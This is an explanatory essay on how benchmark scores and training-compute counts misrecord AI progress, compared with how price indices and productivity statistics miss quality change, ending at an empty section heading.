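# How benchmark scores and compute counts misrecord AI progress

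## What benchmark scores and compute counts record

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means, roughly, that models come to do more, or to do the same with fewer resources. Researchers, companies and governments follow it mainly through two numbers. One is a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The other is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Compute is an input to training, while a score is an attempt to measure the result. Most people who use these numbers care about capability, meaning what a model can do. Nobody can observe capability directly, so benchmarks sample it, much as an exam samples what a pupil knows.

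Benchmark scores can rise while training compute falls, so compute alone can make progress look like decline. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that summer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review with contributions from over 100 experts, that OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5 nonetheless does better on a range of benchmarks. Earlier GPT releases had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the version before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

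### How developers train a model and run it

A modern AI model is a neural network, which turns an input into an output using a very large collection of numbers called parameters or weights. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their basic operation is to predict the next token. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text and other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the network further on selected examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

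Once the developer puts the model to use, running it is called inference, and inference compute is the computation it uses to produce answers. Inference compute matters more than it used to because reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and tend to answer hard questions better when they have more computation. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and extra inference compute, although larger pre-training runs still help.

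### How to count training compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model. What counts as training is partly a matter of convention. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the European Union's guidelines ask developers to include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps the most widely used database of AI models, added fine-tuning to the total in its 2024 *Epoch Database Guide* but now records it in a separate column.

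When a laboratory does not publish the figure, outsiders have to reconstruct it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out how. If the hardware is known, they multiply chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by a utilization rate, since chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data and typically reach only 30–50% of their peak. OpenAI reported, for example, that its 2020 image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations per second, so at 30% utilization the total is

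2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

If outsiders know the size of the model and its training data, they can count the operations instead. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens in the dataset × passes through the data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on one pass through 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the information, because it doesn't require guessing utilization.

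The most secretive laboratories may publish neither kind of detail. Epoch AI then sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is public, and reads off the compute that matches the other model's score. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a table, but using the estimates to study how scores depend on compute would be circular, and Epoch AI tells users to leave them out of that analysis.

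Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute as confident, likely or speculative, with 90% intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively, in either direction. Its GPT-4 estimate is speculative and rests on secondhand reports. Transformer cites leaked data indicating that the training run used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days.

### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

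The simplest benchmarks are multiple-choice exams. A program compares the model's choices with an answer key, and the score is the percentage that are correct. Other benchmarks require a number, or a change to a piece of software that must then pass automated tests. Percentage scores can be slightly misleading. Random guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, so a model that can correctly answer half the questions and guesses on the rest scores about 62.5%. Faulty questions or wrong answer keys can also keep even a perfect model below 100%.

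A percentage point is also not a fixed amount of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by estimating a capability scale: one number per model, worked out statistically from its scores on many benchmarks. They assume that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary (they took both from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading), so only differences between models carry information.

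GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 2.65. At those values, the equation predicts that GPT-4 will score about 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 about 93%, a gain of ten points. On a hypothetical benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 2.65, they would score 26% and 50%, a gain of 24 points. The difference in capability is the same, but the gain on WinoGrande is less than half as large because it is the easier test and both models already score near the top, where it begins to saturate.

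The scale assumes that one number can describe a model, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it can't do so cleanly. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, do better than the equation predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The scale still predicts most scores fairly well, and Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of it as its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on that index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

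In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that laboratories track perplexity, an output measure that needs no exam. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not trained on, so lower is better. On OpenAI's own test data the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for recent models. The measure applies to the model after pre-training, so it misses whatever post-training adds. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years of progress separate them. Laboratories also cut text into tokens differently, which makes their perplexity figures hard to compare.

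### Effective compute

To connect the input with the output, researchers ask how much less compute a newer method needs for the same result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, put it this way: one algorithm is twice as good as another if it reaches the same benchmark result with half the compute. The efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms or data cut the training compute needed for a given capability. Many people call it algorithmic progress. Multiply it in and the result is effective compute:

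effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date.

Tom Davidson's model of AI progress for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, uses the same identity, and gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with the software of 2020. Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add:

log(effective compute) = log(training compute) + log(efficiency gain).

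Suppose training compute grows 4× a year and efficiency 3×. Effective compute then grows 12× a year, but a compute count records only the 4×. On a log scale, that is 56% of the growth (0.60 of 1.08 in base-10 logarithms). After three years the count has grown 64-fold and effective compute 1,728-fold, a 27-fold difference that comes from efficiency gains. These are round numbers, but the efficiency figure is close to the 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which works out at a little under 3× a year.

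The identity still depends on benchmarks. The efficiency gain is the reduction in compute needed to reach the same capability, and somebody has to decide when two models are equally capable, as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pointed out in a 2026 update to its model. If the chosen benchmark misses an improvement, the estimates of the efficiency gain and effective compute will both be too low. The identity also treats efficiency as a single multiplier that applies equally to small and huge training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt this, since it finds that much of the gain may appear only at large scale.

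### Errors of level, growth rate and cause

People who say that a measure "understates progress" may mean that its level is wrong, so that every figure is too low, that its growth rate is wrong, or that its total is right but attributed to the wrong cause.

A count can get the level wrong and still give the right growth rate, as long as it is always off by the same proportion. For example, a laboratory's true training compute might quadruple every year while two people miscount it.

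| Year | True compute | Count that catches half every year | Count that catches 80%, then 60%, then 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 240 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 800 | 720 |
| Growth per year | 4× | 4× | 3× |

The count that always covers half of the compute is far too low but shows the correct growth rate. The other count is closer to the true amount in the first two years, but its growth rate is wrong throughout. Recorded growth equals true growth times the share covered this year divided by the share covered last year, here 4 × 0.75 = 3. The series 80, 240, 720 would not make a reader suspicious, since it grows at a steady 3×. If the shares were instead 80%, 80% and 40%, recorded growth would fall from 4× to 2×, and a change in coverage would look like a slowdown at the laboratory. A count of pre-training alone can show this false slowdown when developers move their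 spending into post-training.

A capability scale behaves like a logarithm, so an error of the same number of points for every model doesn't change the measured gains. An index that places every model five points too low still shows the right gain per year. Errors in raw percentages distort gains more easily, because the floor and ceiling compress differences between scores by varying amounts.

Crediting the wrong cause is harder to spot, because every recorded number can be correct. Suppose an index rises 10 points a year while training compute quadruples (two doublings). If each doubling of compute adds 3 points, compute accounts for 6 of the 10 and better methods account for the other 4. Another 1.33 doublings would have added the same 4 points, so the efficiency gain is 2.5× a year. An analyst who assumes each doubling adds 4 points also accounts for all 10, but credits 8 to compute and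 2 to methods, which implies an efficiency gain of only 1.4× a year.

Estimates of how much a doubling of compute adds to a score can be wrong because developers do not assign compute at random. If they give their largest runs to the methods that already look best, large runs do well partly because of the methods, but a statistical fit attributes the gain to size. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) argues that this problem affects almost every attempt to infer efficiency gains from historical records. The mistake does not affect forecasts while both trends continue. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same pace, one analyst would expect 4 points a year and the other 2.

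### Who relies on the two measures

In figures updated on November 5, 2026, Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000-fold in all. Its summary of findings gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year. An older estimate in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* was 4–5× a year.

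Forecasters need to know the cause of growth as well as its rate, because they have to say what happens if one input slows. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute. It then extrapolates the trend in a benchmark measure, the time horizon, to estimate how much effective compute would let an AI replace a company's entire coding staff. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. An error in either effective compute or the time horizon therefore affects the forecast date. In its 2026 update, the group adds estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and calls the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

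Regulators' rules depend on the level of training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is presumed to be general-purpose, and one above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, so its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" (quoted in Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). Developers can consult their own logs, but outsiders have to estimate. An outside estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP that is accurate to within a factor of 3 could describe a model above or below the 10^25 threshold. With compute growing 5× a year, that factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, and the factor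 of 31 on a speculative estimate equals a little over two years.

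## How economists treat quality change that statistics miss

Government statisticians had to decide when two different products are equally good long before AI researchers did. To separate higher prices from more or better goods, they subtract inflation from the growth in spending. If spending rises 5% and the price index rises 3%, they report real growth of about 2%. If the index overstates inflation by one point, real growth was about 3%. An index can overstate inflation when statisticians treat improved products as unchanged or leave out new ones. On the difficulty of judging quality, *Quality Change in the CPI* (Hulten, 1997) quotes Adam Smith's remark that quality is "so very disputable a matter" that all information about it is somewhat uncertain.

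### How a price index misses a better product

The best-known US price index is the Consumer Price Index (CPI), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes every month. BLS collectors return to the same shops and record the prices of the same items. A matched-model index follows the price of each unchanged product and doesn't compare new products with the ones they replace. Quality can't distort its comparisons because the products being compared are identical. Problems start when a better product arrives, as in the table, where product B enters at A's price with twice the quality.

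| Month | Price of A (10 units of quality) | Price of B (20 units) | Matched-model index | Lowest price per unit of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | not yet on sale | 100 | $10 |
| 2 | $100 | $100 | 100 | $5 |
| 3 | withdrawn | $100 | 100 | $5 |

The index compares A with A, and then B with B. No step compares B with A, so the index stays at 100 while the price per unit of quality halves. If people spend the same total on these products every month, the official figures show no growth in real output, although buyers who switch to B now get twice as much. (This assumes that one B is worth two As, which is plausible for memory cards and less so for shoes.)

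The index would have been right if the seller of A had cut its price to $50 when B came out. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) explain in a Federal Reserve note, *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, that the matched-model method relies on this kind of competition. The discount on the old version then measures what the new features are worth. If sellers keep the old price until they withdraw the product, there is no discount for the index to record.

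*Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) cites earlier work showing that every microprocessor launched in 2000 and 2001 changed price within four quarters, while only 20% of those launched from 2010 to 2013 did. Intel introduced its i5-6400 chip in 2015 at $182 and replaced it in 2017 with the i5-7400, also at $182. The new chip ran at 3.0 GHz instead of 2.7, with the same core count, cache size and power draw. Between early 2009 and late 2019, the average performance score of Intel chips priced from $200 to $299 rose from 3,484 to 11,221. A strict matched-model index, which tracks only price changes for the same model, would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

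Price collectors for the CPI often find that an item is no longer on the shelf and has to be replaced. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite an estimate that about 4% of CPI price quotations each month involve a replacement, or roughly 48 replacements a year for every 100 items. The way replacements are handled therefore matters. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), a report by five economists to the US Senate Finance Committee, describes five methods the BLS used. To see how much their results can differ, suppose a $120 appliance replaces a $100 model. Other appliances rose 3% in price, the new features cost the maker $12 to add, and their market value is statistically estimated at $25.

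| Method | Treatment of the $20 difference | Recorded price change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | Counts all of it as inflation | +20% |
| Deletion | Drops the item and uses the price change of similar goods | +3% |
| Linking | Counts all of it as quality, if the two models were on sale together | 0% |
| Cost estimation | Subtracts what the new features cost to make | +8% |
| Hedonic regression | Subtracts what buyers pay for the new features | −5% |

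The same replacement can count as 20% inflation or as a 5% price cut, depending on how its quality is valued. The commission worried more about improvements that come without a price rise, such as appliances that need fewer repairs or use less electricity. The CPI did not systematically account for these improvements.

### How a hedonic regression works

A hedonic index uses a regression of price on measured quality to find the price change at constant quality. It assumes that price differences between products on sale at the same time show what buyers will pay for each feature. Any price difference between two dates that those feature values don't explain is inflation or deflation.

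Suppose a shop sells three laptops that differ only in memory, and a year later it has replaced all three with new models.

| Memory | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | $400 | |
| 4 GB | $600 | $480 |
| 8 GB | $900 | $720 |
| 16 GB | | $1,080 |

The average price has risen from $633 to $760, or 20%. A matched-model index has nothing to follow, since no model is on sale in both years. The statistician instead pools the six prices and fits the equation

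ln(price) = a + b × log₂(memory) + d × (1 in year 2, 0 in year 1).

The coefficient b, the value of memory, is 0.405. Since e^0.405 is 1.5, each doubling of memory multiplies the price by 1.5. The coefficient d, the change in price between the two years for a laptop with the same memory, is −0.223, and e^−0.223 is 0.8. Laptop prices at constant quality have therefore fallen by 20%, while the average price has risen by 20%. Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality-Adjusted Unit Value Index* that a shift toward better models also explains why the average price of real notebook computers has risen.

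Real products have many features, and a regression never fits their prices perfectly. Adams and Sawyer ran the regression on 183 prices of Intel chips from the last two quarters of 2017, using eight characteristics, including the number of cores, the amount of cache and a performance score. Together the variables explained 92% of the variation in the logarithm of price. A chip with 10% more cores cost about 11% more, other things equal. The coefficient for the second of the two quarters was −0.026, which means that prices fell by 2.6% after adjusting for the characteristics, but the standard error was 0.036, so the data were also consistent with no change. A matched-model index would have shown zero change for the 79 chips on sale in both quarters, since none of them changed price.

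The regression also gave the performance score a negative coefficient, as if buyers paid less for a faster chip. Performance depends on the other characteristics, which makes their effects hard to separate, so a regression can predict prices well while its individual coefficients make little sense. In simulations, Adams and Sawyer found that with so few chips, the simple regression came closer to the right answer than more flexible versions. Its estimates varied less from sample to sample, though they could have more bias, meaning error in one direction that more data doesn't remove.

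A regression can't put a value on a feature that nobody recorded. Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Adjustment at Scale*, used a method meant to reduce this problem. They first regress prices on the recorded features and use the part of each price that the features don't explain as a stand-in for unrecorded quality. They then regress price changes on both the features and that unexplained part. They applied the method to sales records for memory cards, coffee makers, headphones, boys' jeans and work shoes, and to food, for which they used a neural network on short text descriptions of the products. Their preferred index rose 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points a year less than a traditional one, with especially large gaps for consumer technology. Quality accounts for only part of the gap, because their index also allows for shoppers who switch to cheaper goods.

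Statistical offices often use less ambitious methods. Since 2000, the BLS has had its collectors switch to newer personal computers before the old ones disappear. According to BLS's *Measuring Price Change in the CPI*, its usual replacement procedure would soon leave only the lowest-quality computers in the sample. After each switch, analysts adjust the price for the difference in quality, using the cost of components such as processors and memory.

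### Estimates of how much the statistics miss

The Boskin Commission estimated that the US consumer price index (CPI) would overstate the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. It attributed 0.4 points to substitution, because the CPI priced a fixed basket while shoppers buy less of whatever becomes relatively expensive. Another 0.1 came from shoppers moving to discount stores, and the remaining 0.6 came from new and improved products. At 1.1 points a year, the measured cost of living would be about 24% too high after twenty years. The error also costs governments money, because pensions and tax brackets follow the CPI. The commission cited a projection that the bias would add $691 billion to the US national debt by 2006.

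To get the 0.6 figure, the commissioners went through the CPI category by category, and where they lacked studies they used judgment or borrowed estimates from related products. One source of the problem was that new products tend to become much cheaper in their first years, and the CPI often added them after that. Americans bought room air conditioners in large numbers in 1951, but the CPI did not include them until 1964. The price of video recorders fell from about $1,000 in the late 1970s to $200 by the mid-1980s, but they did not enter the index until 1987. When the commission reported, more than 40 million Americans had mobile phones, and the CPI still did not include them.

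In *Cellular Telephone, New Products, and the CPI* (1999), the economist Jerry Hausman estimated how much leaving cellular phones out of the CPI had biased it. His method sets a new product's price before launch at the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it, so the launch counts as a fall from that price to the actual one. To find that price, Hausman estimated how demand for mobile service changed with what it cost and extended the demand curve to zero sales. He concluded that the telephone part of the CPI had overstated inflation by between 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points a year. The method counts the gain from a product's launch, which adding the product to the index later would miss. But the curve has to extend far beyond any observed price, so the result depends on the shape the economist chooses for it.

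Quality change is easier to measure for light, since one number captures most of what people want from a lamp. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1997), William Nordhaus worked out the price of a lumen-hour, a fixed quantity of light, from ancient oil lamps to modern fluorescent bulbs. A conventional index follows the prices of candles, kerosene and electricity, and misses most of the gain when people move from one to the next. Nordhaus calculated that such an index would have overstated the growth in the price of light by about 3.6% a year since 1800, or roughly a thousandfold in total. Lighting shows how large the error can become, but few products have improved as much, so it is a poor guide to the average product.

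In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017), David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel compared the official producer price index for microprocessors with their own hedonic index. From about 2008 to 2013, the official index fell by less than 10% a year and theirs by more than 40%. The 2.6% quarterly fall that Adams and Sawyer measured for late 2017 equals only about 10% a year. The two studies cover different periods and measure quality differently, and a hedonic index can be very sensitive to both.

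Philippe Aghion and four co-authors took on the whole economy in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019). When a product disappears because a competitor has made a better one, statisticians often assume that its price moved like the prices of the products that survived. But the surviving products are the ones that nobody has yet improved on, so the assumption leaves out the replacements that did most to lower the real price. Aghion and his co-authors saw that market shares hold a clue. If the newcomers really are better value, they should take sales from the survivors. In their model

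missing growth per year = yearly percentage fall in the survivors' market share ÷ (σ − 1),

where σ measures how readily buyers switch between products. With σ equal to 4, a 1.5% yearly fall in the survivors' share implies half a point of missing growth. Using census records of which US business establishments opened, closed and continued, they estimated that official figures missed about half a point of growth a year from 1983 to 2013. Most of it came from hotels and restaurants, and little from manufacturing. The approach needs no data on product features at all. It does assume that newcomers gain share because they offer better value, when some may simply have advertised more or found better locations.

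### When the adjustment goes too far

The BLS did not accept the Boskin estimate. In a 1998 journal article, *Working to Improve the Consumer Price Index*, its commissioner, Katharine Abraham, and her colleagues Greenlees and Moulton agreed that the CPI ought to track the cost of living and that a fixed basket overstates it, but they disputed much of the Boskin commission's evidence on quality. The commission had assumed, for example, that the CPI captured none of the increase in the durability of cars, but the BLS had been adjusting car prices since 1992 for better corrosion protection, longer-lasting spark plugs and many other improvements. The commission based its estimate for clothing, one percentage point a year, on the prices of unchanged items in the Sears catalogue. For food and drink, it relied on its own judgment of what greater variety in shops and restaurants was worth.

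Abraham and colleagues also showed that the usual methods can attribute too much of a price increase to better quality. Many sellers wait for a new model before they raise a price. Suppose a shop sells a coat for $50 all season and then brings in a nearly identical one at $60. Linking treats the whole $10 as better quality, so the index stays flat although coats cost 20% more. The BLS had found evidence of this in clothing and had changed its methods there. This error is the opposite of the one in the table of products A and B. When a new model replaces an old one, the direction of the error depends on whether the price gap between them is larger or smaller than what the improvement is worth.

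Quality can also decline. Abraham and colleagues list less comfortable air travel, worse higher education and poorer customer service as declines that analysts had noticed but the CPI had not recorded. They thought the commission had looked for upward errors far more systematically than for downward ones. That is a fair criticism of any survey that looks only for missed improvements, since it will find errors in only one direction. The New York Review of Books reported that some economists thought the BLS overestimated quality improvements by at least as much as the commission thought it underestimated them.

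Boskin (1998) and the other commissioners saw no reason to change their estimate of the bias. After the BLS adopted several improvements, former commissioners put the remaining bias at 0.73 to 0.9 points a year, according to *Consumer Price Index*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. They blamed most of it on quality change and new products. Substitution bias is comparatively easy to correct, because that takes only better data on what people buy and a better formula. But the BLS conceded that it had no good way to measure quality changes such as the extra mobility that patients gain from improved knee surgery.

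Newer methods can also err in the other direction and make inflation look too low. Ehrlich and colleagues tested an index that infers the appeal of products from changes in what shoppers buy, without data on features. For their product groups, even a fairly strict version rose between 3.2 and 12.4 points a year less than the traditional index. The results depended heavily on how they defined a product that has stayed on the market, and the basic version often gave implausibly low inflation. Their hedonic index barely moved under small changes of this kind, which is a good reason to trust it more.

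### The Solow residual

Quality errors also distort estimates of productivity, and there they can push in both directions at once. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Economists who want to know how much of its growth comes from better technology, and how much simply from more machines, use a calculation that Robert Solow introduced in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957). It starts from the growth of output and subtracts the growth of each input, weighted by that input's share of national income:

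residual = output growth − capital's share × capital growth − labour's share × labour growth.

The Solow residual, or total factor productivity, is the growth in output that measured inputs do not explain. Solow found that output per hour in the US private non-farm economy doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that more capital explained only about an eighth of the rise. He called the rest technical change, a label that covers everything the calculation leaves out, including errors in the data.

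The table shows the effect of missed quality improvements. Capital's share of income is one third and labour's is two thirds, and all growth rates are in percent a year. In the example, statisticians miss 3 points of yearly quality improvement in machines and 0.6 points in the economy's output.

| Figures used | Output growth | Capital growth | Labour growth | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
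| Corrected for better machines | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Corrected for better output | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.93 |
| Corrected for both | 3.6 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

The residual is too high when statistics miss improvements in inputs, because output then grows for a reason the input figures don't show, and too low when they miss improvements in output. Correcting only one of these errors can leave the estimate further from the truth than the raw figures do. In this example, the correct residual is 0.93, but correcting only the output figure moves the estimate from 1.33 to 1.93. Estimates of AI's efficiency gain come from the same kind of subtraction, with training compute as the measured input.

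Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches, who both later sat on the Boskin Commission, argued in *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967) that better measurement of inputs would remove most of the residual, the part of output growth that input growth doesn't explain. Using data on the US private economy from 1945 to 1965, they corrected the price indices for investment goods and adjusted for a better-educated workforce and for how intensively firms used their equipment. These changes raised the share of output growth explained by inputs from 52% to 97%. The economist Edward Denison objected especially to the adjustment for equipment use, and Jorgenson and Griliches later gave up much of it, which left a larger residual. The dispute did not overturn their main point that unrecorded improvements in inputs end up in the residual, where they are counted as technological progress.

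### Whether bad measurement explains the productivity slowdown

US labour productivity grew about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and about 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. The slowdown coincided with smartphones, internet search and social media, many of them free, so some economists and technology executives suspected that productivity was growing as fast as ever and the statistics were missing it.

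Mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if the error had grown. If the official figures had understated growth by half a point throughout, true productivity growth would have fallen from 3.3% to 1.8%, the same 1.5-point drop as in the official figures. Aghion and his co-authors estimated that the missing growth did not increase much after 2005, so it could not explain the slowdown.

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf agreed that official statistics missed a good deal of improvement in computer equipment and software, and that the error had become worse for some products. But American factories were making fewer of those products, and correcting the error made the slowdown in labour productivity larger. For example, if computers are 2% of a country's output and the statistics miss 10 points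 of yearly improvement in them, measured growth is 0.2 points too low. If the share then falls to 1% while the missed improvement rises to 12 points, measured growth is only 0.12 points too low. Correcting both periods therefore adds more growth to the earlier one. The effect on total factor productivity was smaller, because computers are an output of the firms that make them and an input for the firms that buy them, so the two corrections partly cancel.

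They dealt with free services separately. When people find directions more easily or enjoy talking to friends online, they get more out of their own time. This is a real gain in welfare, but it doesn't mean that businesses are producing more per hour of work, which is what the productivity figures are meant to measure. They also judged the gain too small to make up for slower growth in the market economy.

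In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson estimated that US output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or more than $8,000 per person, if productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate. He asked whether the value that statistics missed could be that large, and found four pieces of evidence against it.

- Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown had no relation to how much information technology a country made or used.
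- Existing estimates of what people gain from the internet beyond what they pay for it fell far short of $2.7 trillion.
- If the technology industries had produced even a modest share of the missing output, their true growth would have to have been several times the recorded rate.
- National income had exceeded measured national output, as it might if firms paid workers to make things that they then gave away. But the gap opened before the slowdown, and the extra income went to owners of capital and not to workers.

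Each of these lines of evidence has gaps. Estimates of the value of free services, for instance, vary widely with the method. Together they suggest that measurement error explains at most a small part of the productivity slowdown, but they don't show that official growth figures are right. Martin Feldstein, in *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income, and Productivity* (2017), argued that official growth is at best a lower bound, with no indication of how far below the truth it lies. His argument is compatible with the conclusion of Byrne, Fernald, Reinsdorf and Syverson that productivity growth really did slow down.

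### Software prices in 2026

In 2026 AI brought the same argument to inflation statistics. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes the Federal Reserve's preferred measure of inflation, the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). Prices in its category "computer software and accessories" had fallen about 5% a year for decades. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun 2026) reports that they then rose 14.5% in the year to May 2026, the largest increase in a series that began in 1977. Between November 2025 and March 2026 alone they rose about 20%, or 73% at an annual rate.

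Barbarino and colleagues doubted that all of this was inflation. The BEA took the figure directly from the CPI, which makes no quality adjustment for software. If a company adds an AI assistant to its spreadsheet program and raises the subscription price, the whole increase may count as inflation, even though customers are getting a better product. Continuous updates make quality change harder to measure with a matched-model index, because no old version stays on sale at a discount that could be used to estimate the value of the new features. Customers may also use the AI features more heavily under a flat subscription. If the company raises the price to cover the computing bill, they are partly paying for a larger quantity.

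To estimate the size of the error, the three economists used AI benchmarks to measure how much software had improved. They compared successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models released around the start and end of the four months. Across 117 comparisons, the newer versions scored 39.4% better on average. Since consumers don't use most of what the benchmarks test, the economists assumed that only a quarter or a half of the gain showed up as better consumer software. They also removed the effect of flash drives and blank discs, which the CPI includes but the BEA's category doesn't. Flash drives had become about 70% more expensive as data centres bought up memory chips.

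| Assumption | Software and accessories | Core PCE (all items except food and energy) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | +73.1% | 4.38% |
| Without flash drives and discs | +52.0% | 4.22% |
| Also counting a quarter of the benchmark gain as quality | +22.0% | 3.96% |
| Also counting half of it | +1.1% | 3.73% |
| Software continuing its old trend | −5.3% | 3.65% |

These are all annual rates for the four months to March 2026. Barbarino and colleagues conclude that measurement error may explain from a quarter to well over half of the category's contribution to core inflation.

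The lower end of that range is weak because the calculation behind it treats accessories as 30% of the index and removes their contribution without reassigning that weight to software. By the same figures, software alone rose 74%, slightly more than the published index. Almost all of a convincing correction therefore has to come from quality, and its size depends on how much of the benchmark gain is counted as quality improvement. Counting none of the gain leaves software prices rising 20% in four months. Counting a quarter of it reduces the rise to about 10%, and counting all of it would turn the rise into a fall of about 14%.

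The average benchmark gain also depends on which tests are included, because the same improvement in a model raises its score more on some tests than on others. Nobody knows how much more a household would pay for a spreadsheet because the model behind it does better at mathematics or programming. A hedonic regression would estimate this from the prices of software with and without the features, whereas the 39.4% comes from scores alone. The argument that the published figure misses some improvement is sound, but the note's estimates of how much are closer to illustrations than measurements.

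The BEA changed its method soon afterwards, for a different reason. It announced in *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) that from September 30 a composite index would replace the CPI figure, to better reflect the mix of products in the category. The composite combines the CPI for software with producer prices for video games and for web hosting. Richter (2026), in *Not Even the Massive Changes of Methodology Can Get PCE Inflation Back*, reports that the revisions cut the category's inflation rate for the year to July from 21.2% to 12.3%. Changing the product mix thus lowered the rate by almost nine percentage points without any measurement of quality.

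The timing drew suspicion because the Federal Reserve was under political pressure to lower interest rates and the BEA had revised several categories that were pushing inflation up. Alan Detmeister, an economist at the bank UBS, estimated in Herald Business' *Commerce Dept. methodology tweak could lower key inflation gauge* that the software change alone would take about 0.1 points off PCE inflation, and wondered why the agency had picked these items. In El Cronista's *Estados Unidos cambia el índice de inflación que sigue la Fed*, the analyst Omair Sharif said the changes had solid arguments behind them but looked bad. The BEA answered that its staff had made routine decisions to keep the figures accurate. One of the new index's three components is still the CPI for software, which is not adjusted for quality, so part of any price rise that pays for added AI features still counts as inflation.

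## What a count of training compute leaves out

A count of training compute gives every FLOP the same weight, whatever the developer did with it. People use the count to measure the resources behind a model and as a rough guide to what the model can do. Most omissions make the count too low for at least one of these purposes. For example, leaving out an abandoned training run understates the resources used, even if the run added nothing to the finished model.

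### Better algorithms and better data

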